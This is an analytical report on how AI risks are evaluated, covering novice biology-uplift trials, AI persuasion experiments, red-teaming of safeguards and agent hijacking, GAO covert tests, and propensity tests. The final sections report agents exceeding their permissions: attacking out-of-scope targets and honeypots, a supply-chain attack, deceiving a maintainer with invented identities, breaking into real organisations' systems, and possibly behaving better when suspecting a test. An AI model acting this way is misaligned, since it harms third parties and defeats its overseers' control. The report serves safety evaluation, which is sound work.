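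Testers can study refusals without human participants, but not uplift. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Uplift is the difference between how people perform with the model and how others perform without it, but the reported scores come from models answering alone. If a search engine would have given the novice the same answer, the model adds nothing. If the model is wrong, the novice may be worse off than without it, because a wrong answer in chemistry can look much like a right one. The best model's score on the 600 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points. Adding questions would shrink that margin, but the test would still measure only the model's knowledge of chemistry.

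### From exam questions to people at work

Question sets are the cheapest way to gather evidence on uplift. With more money and time, testers can have experts judge longer answers, or ask people to write plans with and without a model. Randomised trials in which people do the actual work are the most expensive method, but they come closest to a real attempt.

A question set is more informative when people answer it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate over eight sets of computer-based tasks, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Scale AI, which worked on the study with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities, reported that the novices with models also beat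 trained experts on several of the sets.

People using a model may score lower than the model does on its own. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Experts averaged 22% on portions of it and novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% on their own, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The gap may be partly because the models tested alone were newer. But novices probably also miss much of what a model knows, because they ask the wrong question or cannot tell which answer to trust.

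Experts can judge longer answers than an exam allows. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes tasks in which a model writes a complete laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two language models mark the protocol on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. To check the marking, UK AISI had some protocols tested in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. These results show that the instructions can work, but not that a beginner could follow them.

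UK AISI then asked people without a scientific background to write such protocols themselves. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9, if UK AISI used the usual level). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The report doesn't give the two groups' success rates, and the same ratio fits quite different ones. For example, the rates could be 2% with only the internet and about 9% with a model, or 50% and 82%.

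Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of 2026 models in which novices had five hours to write a plan for making a virus that could serve as a weapon. Each novice could use only one model, either an early version of Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3. The marking scheme listed 14 things that a workable plan should contain. The comparison suited Reflection's question of whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people could already get.

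Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices, but this does not follow from the data. The sample was small and included one extreme result, so the trial is poor evidence that an effect is absent. A comparison between two models also cannot show what either adds to an internet search. Reflection acknowledges that a written plan does not show whether a novice has the laboratory skill, the access to materials, or the ability to fix what goes wrong.

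### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Laboratory evidence is scarce. Before 2026, public studies were very small or very short. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) reports a small pilot with volunteers who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

The largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial, which recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, funded it together with two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory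 board, and the funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. Several AI companies also helped with design and operations. The researchers registered their main question before the work began, which limits how far anyone could have biased the result afterwards.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the assignment. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the tasks did not combine into a dangerous process. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions,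 and the people who marked their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

### What the trial could have detected

With only nine completions in total, chance strongly influenced the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect 90% of the time. The experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The work was much harder for novices than the pilot tests had suggested.

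The internet group had five completions, so the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant under the trial's own test. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true completion rate with a model would have had to be roughly 22%, more than three times the rate without one. Hong and colleagues estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial would need about 280 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the rate.

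A doubling would matter a great deal for public safety, because twice as many people could do the work. The trial makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a moderate one and does not prove that models gave novices no help.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together, so that they could use partial successes, which the main measure leaves out. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling, though the estimated probability that the effect was positive was 86%. The researchers added this analysis after the fact, so it should count for less than a planned one.

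Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the model group than in the internet group. An attacker with more than eight weeks might use such a head start to complete a project.

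### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The small effect has two main explanations, which lead to different forecasts. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by watching and doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a better chatbot will not help novices much.

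The other explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. When novices were assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and the novices could not tell. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported on a study of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that incorrect advice was frequent, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If errors were a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial today could find considerably more uplift. But more accurate advice does not show that novices would do better in the laboratory, and nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of its own trial.

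UK AISI reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It published no numbers and did not describe a comparison group, so the findings show that novices can succeed with a model, but not how much the model helped. The link between use and success may partly reflect motivation, since diligent people may both ask more questions and work more carefully. In the Active Site trial, participants who used models more were somewhat more successful at growing cells, but the link was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

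### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion far more efficiently than laboratory skill. A conversation takes minutes and produces a score on a scale, whereas laboratory trials depend on counting rare successes. Participants in the Active Site trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and nine of them completed the central tasks. UK AISI and Oxford University led a persuasion study that collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, totalling roughly 4,000 hours.

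*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four preregistered experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political subject instead. The experiments used several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

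The researchers gave the human persuaders every encouragement. The debaters helped to choose the topics, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still changed opinions more than every group of humans:

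| Human persuaders | Who they were | Change in opinion compared with the control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 who had reached at least a major international semi-final | 8.3 | 4.6 |
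| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false, so false claims may do little to make an AI less persuasive.

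A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. People gave an average of 21p more than the control group after talking to the AI, and 7p more after talking to a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The difference of about 15p is well established (11p to 18p), but the ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

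Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

The persuasion results are stronger evidence than the biology trials because participants actually changed their minds or gave money. The setting still leaves some doubt, since participants had signed up for paid surveys and talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with an unknown political chatbot. Canvassers usually work face to face, so they lose some of their advantages in a text conversation. The results apply best to campaigns that already hold text conversations with strangers, where a small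 lasting effect could still matter if each person talks to the AI many times.

### Trials and the pace of new models

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost eight months after the first laboratory session. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and participants had GPT-5 for about two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for less than one. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current models could do.

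Some of this delay is avoidable. A permanent laboratory with trained staff and an approved protocol could start a new trial quickly, and early access to a model would allow testing to begin before its release. But novices need weeks to learn laboratory work, and a shorter trial will produce even fewer completions. Even if Executive Order 14409 covered biology, its 30-day limit on government access would be too short for an eight-week trial.

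Evaluators could instead use occasional trials to find out which cheap tests predict success in the laboratory, and then run those tests on every new model. SecureBio and RAND took a step in this direction with their transcript study, in which they identified the advice that misled people and checked whether newer models had improved. Evaluators would still need to repeat the full trial now and then, because a test that predicted success with one generation of models may not do so with the next.

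### What a government can add

Private researchers can run a good randomised trial, as Active Site did, but they know less than the government about real weapons programmes. Intelligence and defence agencies have secret information about which steps in making a weapon have defeated past attempts and which are easy for anyone with basic training. Even a small gain at the step that usually stops people could be serious, whereas a model that doubles success at an easy step changes little. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government brought knowledge of different risks to their partnership, while Scale brought experience in building tests.

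Secret knowledge also changes how testers mark an answer. Suppose a widely copied set of instructions contains an error that only cleared specialists know about. A model that repeats the instructions would look dangerous to a chemist without clearance, although its help would be useless. That chemist could also dismiss a hint that a specialist would recognise as the missing information.

Governments can also use laboratories licensed for dangerous materials and participants with permission to handle them. Trained scientists could stand in for skilled attackers, about whom researchers learn very little from trials with novices. Experts may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can recognise bad answers and ask better questions. Even a government would have to use harmless substitutes in trials with novices, since teaching beginners to make a weapon would create the danger it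 wants to measure.

Britain has invested in this kind of capacity by setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research as well as prevent the misuse of AI. Much of its support comes from the companies whose models it may have to judge. Publishing figures would help outsiders trust its work, and a result such as "4 of 77" would not help an attacker.

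## Tests that attack a model's safeguards

The novices in the Active Site trial used models without the usual filters against dangerous biology questions. A member of the public would have to get past those filters first, so the risk from a capable model also depends on how hard that is. Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them, which is called red-teaming. Some of these tests measure how much effort it takes to get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. Others measure how easily an outsider can make an agent act against its user through the text it reads (agent hijacking). Both kinds of test deal with harm that a person sets out to cause, whereas other tests look for harm that starts with the model.

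### Success rates, expert hours and breadth

Developers usually protect a model in layers. They train it to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers (separate models that detect harmful requests and answers), and ban accounts that are flagged too often. A method that gets past these protections is called a bypass, or jailbreak.

The simplest measure of a safeguard's strength is the success rate, the share of attempts that get through. Another is expert hours, the working time that skilled attackers need to find a bypass. Testers also look at breadth, or how many kinds of forbidden request the same bypass works for. A bypass that works for almost any request in a field is called "universal".

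The time it takes to find a bypass can be misleading without a measure of how many questions the bypass works on. Suppose an attacker wants answers to 50 forbidden questions. If one safeguard requires a separate bypass for each question, and each takes 2 hours to find, the attacker needs 100 hours. If a second safeguard has a universal bypass that takes 40 hours to find, the attacker needs only 40 hours, and anyone who gets a copy needs almost no time. Yet a report that gave only the time to the first bypass would rate the second safeguard as 20 times stronger.

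One working bypass refutes a claim that nobody can defeat a safeguard, but a failure to find one shows only that this team did not manage it with this much effort. If a team finds bypasses at a steady rate, averaging one every *T* hours, the chance of finding none in *H* hours is e^(−*H*/*T*), which falls to 5% when *T* is about *H*/3. A team that works for 300 hours without success can therefore conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that its average time to a bypass is more than about 100 hours. This estimate applies only to people with the same skills and ideas, and another team might try something new and succeed in an afternoon.

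For the same reason, a pass-or-fail verdict is not very informative. Determined testers have broken the safeguards of nearly every leading model, so nearly every model would fail, and a pass might only mean that the testers stopped early. Measuring the expert hours needed to break a safeguard distinguishes one that lasts 5 hours from one that lasts 500. Both eventually fail, but the second would stop most amateurs and give the developer much longer to notice the attack and close the account. Expert hours also show whether this year's safeguard is better than last year's. The figures are comparable only if the reports include the attackers' skill and access.

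### Agent hijacking

Hijacking works because an agent receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one combined input. The agent may therefore follow instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or website while its user believes it is doing the assigned task.

Test results depend heavily on the attacks that testers use, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed in January 2025. The experiment used an agent built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich that pairs an ordinary office task with a malicious one. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then designed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks and keeping others for the final test. The best new attack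 succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they were not designed for.

A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure. The centre later found that none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but a real attacker could design a new one for that model.

The centre also tested whether repeating an attack made it more likely to succeed. Attacks aimed at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing files for ransom, succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, an average of 80% succeeded at least once. The other 20% failed every time, and the average does not show whether those were the harmless attacks or the dangerous ones.

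### A public competition

A small team soon runs out of ideas, so evaluators also invite the public to attack models. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan held a three-week hijacking competition with $40,000 in prizes. UK AISI co-sponsored it, and the Commerce centre helped to plan the analysis. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

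Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts, and hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% (about one in 200 attempts) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (about one in 12) for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates include beginners' attempts and the failures of skilled people who were still refining an idea, so they do not measure the chance that a finished attack will work. The ranking is also uncertain, because participants chose which scenarios and anonymised models to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models reasoned before answering, while the organisers had switched reasoning off for the rest.

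Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, but some have more time, money or skill than the participants did, so the bound is not firm. The number of successful attacks also kept rising in step with the number of attempts until the end, which suggests that participants were not running out of attacks.

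CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attack worked across 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, but not the other way round. A tester with limited time should therefore develop attacks against the most robust model available. More capable models were only slightly more robust, so developers cannot count on gains in capability to stop these attacks.

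By August 2026 Gray Swan had repeated the competition five times, according to Reflection, which lists the Commerce centre, under its newest name, as a partner. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the October relaunch offered $300,000 in prizes. Larger prizes should attract more hours from experts, but they also make success rates harder to compare between rounds, since a higher rate could come from better attackers or weaker models.

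### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its staff posed as normal users and did not tell the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Random assignment prevented them from giving a platform the scenario on which they expected it to do worst. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on 18 November, reports that all four platforms resisted at some point, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators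 overcame this resistance with common techniques and got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

GAO accepted three limits that Anthropic had raised, according to MeriTalk. The tests covered the products only as they were that spring, were too few to yield reliable statistics, and could not show which platform was safest. The results therefore cannot support a success rate or a ranking. They still support the main finding, that a determined user could get past the safeguards on each product, because one success per product is enough to show this and GAO had one on each.

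The 12-hour figure is only a maximum. A platform's safeguards may have failed after one hour or after eleven, and GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The models were also older versions (Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash), according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*.

GAO did not try out every instruction, but it checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that GAO also found errors, including inaccurate maps, an overlooked barrier and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event.

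AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. That is a serious gap, because GAO also claims that the platforms produced within hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. There was no second group of investigators using only a search engine, so the claim is GAO's judgement and its tests did not measure the time saved.

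OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. The objection has some merit, since MeriTalk notes that the investigators drew partly on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO answered that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that someone could use in an attack. That is enough to support a finding about safeguards, but it does not show how much of each plan came from ChatGPT.

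All four companies described improvements to their safeguards. Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, wrote that it had since improved every layer of its technology. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this result. The replay also used old attacks, as did the test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted them 89% of the time before red-teamers designed new ones. An investigator testing GPT-6 Astra would change the requests until one worked.

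Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans an early hearing on AI risks.

### What developers repaired

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described changes they had made after tests by the Commerce centre and UK AISI. The most serious case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a customer's behalf. The centre found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The centre's team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. If the team had stopped earlier, it would have reported the product as safer than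 it was. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the products, retrain classifiers and fix how it enforced its rules. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal bypass, and its attempts set off so many alarms that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing across three campaigns, but this total does not show how long any one bypass took.

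Anthropic let the US and UK governments attack several versions of its classifiers before and after it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Most of the weaknesses they found led to specific repairs. One universal bypass exposed a more general fault, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company restructured its safeguards in response.

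These accounts come from the companies, which benefit from looking responsive. NIST endorsed them, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the developers gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But neither the companies nor the governments published how often attacks succeeded, or how many hours experts spent on them, before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved.

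Attacks on safeguards are probably the government tests most likely to lead to a repair before release. Engineers can rerun a bypass to see whether their repair worked, and they can often change a filter without retraining the model. If a capability test shows that a model is good at hacking, the developer cannot easily remove that skill without damaging the model's ordinary programming. Safeguard work can also be quick enough to fit between the government's first access and the launch date. Developers have a commercial reason to make the repair too, since customers will not trust an agent that strangers can take over.

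Evaluators need early access to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards before its release. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI would receive Claude Mythos 5.1 only after its release. UK AISI can still report weaknesses then, but customers may be exposed to them in the meantime. Early access matters even more for models with public weights, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published.

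A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate questions, and a model that refused everything would be impossible to misuse but would have no use. When the Commerce centre joined the judges of an earlier red-teaming challenge, Gray Swan (2025) listed excessive refusals among the failures they would assess. Agent hijacking is especially hard to eliminate because, even after a developer blocks individual attacks, the agent still receives instructions and outside material in the same input.

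### Whether to publish

Publishing a weakness can help attackers. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, describing "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research at all. GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which platform had produced which plan.

Publishing the exact text of a working bypass saves an attacker all the expert hours that went into finding it. Reporting only that a bypass exists saves very little time, although it may encourage people to keep trying. Software security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the developer privately, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise addressed weaknesses before describing them publicly, and they left out the details an attacker would need.

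GAO's tests fit this practice only partly. The companies had seen the findings by October, weeks before the public did. But in its October letter Anthropic was still asking for more detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Sharing the full record with each developer in confidence would have made repairs easier without helping anyone else. This is possible even with covert testing, because testers need to keep the tests secret from the developer only until they are over.

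Fixing a flaw before publishing the attack works less well when the attack also succeeds on other companies' models, because one developer's repair leaves the others exposed. The hijacking competition's organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave both governments the full set. They published only 95 attacks, all on the open-weight model Qwen, after checking that none worked on a closed model. This protected the closed models' customers, but people who run their own copies of Qwen may still be vulnerable to them.

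A developer could also delay a repair indefinitely if publication had to wait for it. Security researchers often set a publication deadline for this reason, and a government evaluator could do the same. When the deadline passed, it could publish how many hours experts needed to find the bypass and how broadly it worked, but keep the method secret until the weakness was fixed. Businesses could use this information to decide whether to trust an agent with their email, while attackers would still have to find the bypass themselves.

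## Tests of how a model behaves of its own accord

An agent that meets an obstacle in an ordinary task may also do harm nobody asked for, such as using a password it wasn't given, deleting data that is in the way, or attacking a computer outside its assignment. Propensity tests measure how often a model does such things. They became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking skills.

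### Why propensity is harder to test than capability

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a single test cannot establish how often a model misbehaves, because the rate depends on the situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from UK AISI's tests of that model. In a simulated hacking exercise, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Each figure applies only to the situation tested, because the model has no general rate of misconduct. Testers have to choose which situations to try, and nobody has a list of all those a model will meet.

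Rare cases also matter most, since one break-in can outweigh thousands of uneventful runs. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and flagged serious misconduct in 34 of them, or 0.063%. At that rate, 100 test runs would probably have included no such case.

The model may also notice the test and behave better because of it, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car.

### How testers build and judge a propensity test

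Testers usually give an agent a realistic task and an opportunity to exceed its permissions, and run the task many times. Exceeding them has to help with the task, or the agent would have no reason to do it. The agent also needs an acceptable alternative, such as asking the user or reporting that it could not finish. The testers do not suggest the forbidden action, because the test would then measure obedience.

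OpenAI built one such test from very hard hacking exercises. It hid a second copy of the answer in infrastructure outside the assigned target (a "honeypot"), which an agent could reach only with considerable effort. With production safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a milder test, agents doing office work met a barrier such as an access-denied error, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra.

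A program can check whether an agent attacked a honeypot, but most misconduct takes more judgement to identify. For the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI had another model read the agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and rate any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

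In one case at that level, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. The model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The user had not mentioned the key, and sensible people might disagree about whether the request covered using it, so the rate depends on the judge as well as the model. Comparisons between models are more reliable than single rates if the same judge rates both, because some of the judge's errors will cancel out.

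### GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI tested whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, which involves planting malicious code in software that other people will install. The model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It could not reach any real network, and other language models wrote the responses of every tool and website. The model's cyber classifiers were off during the test.

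According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a completed attack on out-of-scope targets. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack. The smallest number of runs per model that gives both percentages is 48, with a completed attack in 14 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 3 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, though UK AISI may have done more. Even with 48 runs each, the gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

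The 29.2% rate is well above the 12% in OpenAI's system card, which came out more than three weeks earlier. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so it may have changed the scenarios or the definition of an attack. Both figures come from scenarios that testers built to provoke misconduct, so ordinary use would presumably produce far less of it.

In the runs most likely to lead to an attack, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought always included reasoning about what was in scope. It often asked the user for permission, which neither older model did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human contractor might also take the reply as qualified approval, but would be unlikely to take it as permission to attack a third party's software.

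UK AISI's main caveat is that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra often considered that possibility and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulated world. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated and then attacked them. UK AISI therefore thinks GPT-6 Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such an attempt.

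UK AISI and OpenAI rank the two models in opposite order. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much worse than GPT-6 Astra on the honeypot test but much better on the supply-chain test. Skill may explain part of the reversal. If only completed attacks count, a model that tries and fails scores the same as one that never tries, so a more capable model can look worse without being more inclined to attack. But UK AISI also saw GPT-6 Astra engage in unsanctioned activity more often in general, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, and most of its own tests support that, but the supply-chain test does not. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single ranking of models by their conduct.

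### Nineteen actions on the live internet

The supply-chain test imitates an incident at UK AISI. In late July 2026 its staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access to download tools. On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

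UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

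Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. The figures show that Mythos 5 could and sometimes did act this way under these conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere.

People disagree about how much the test was to blame. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing classifiers. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. UK AISI accepts that the test's design contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

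These faults explain much of what happened, but in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly and still went outside it. Open internet access explains how an agent could reach a stranger, but an agent that respected other people's interests would not have tried to deceive one.

### Breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

UK AISI disclosed its incident on 4 August, and another independent tester reported similar behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

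The largest incident had happened earlier in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security.

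Anthropic has described four incidents, involving seven runs of tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was targeting a real company but assumed this was allowed because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

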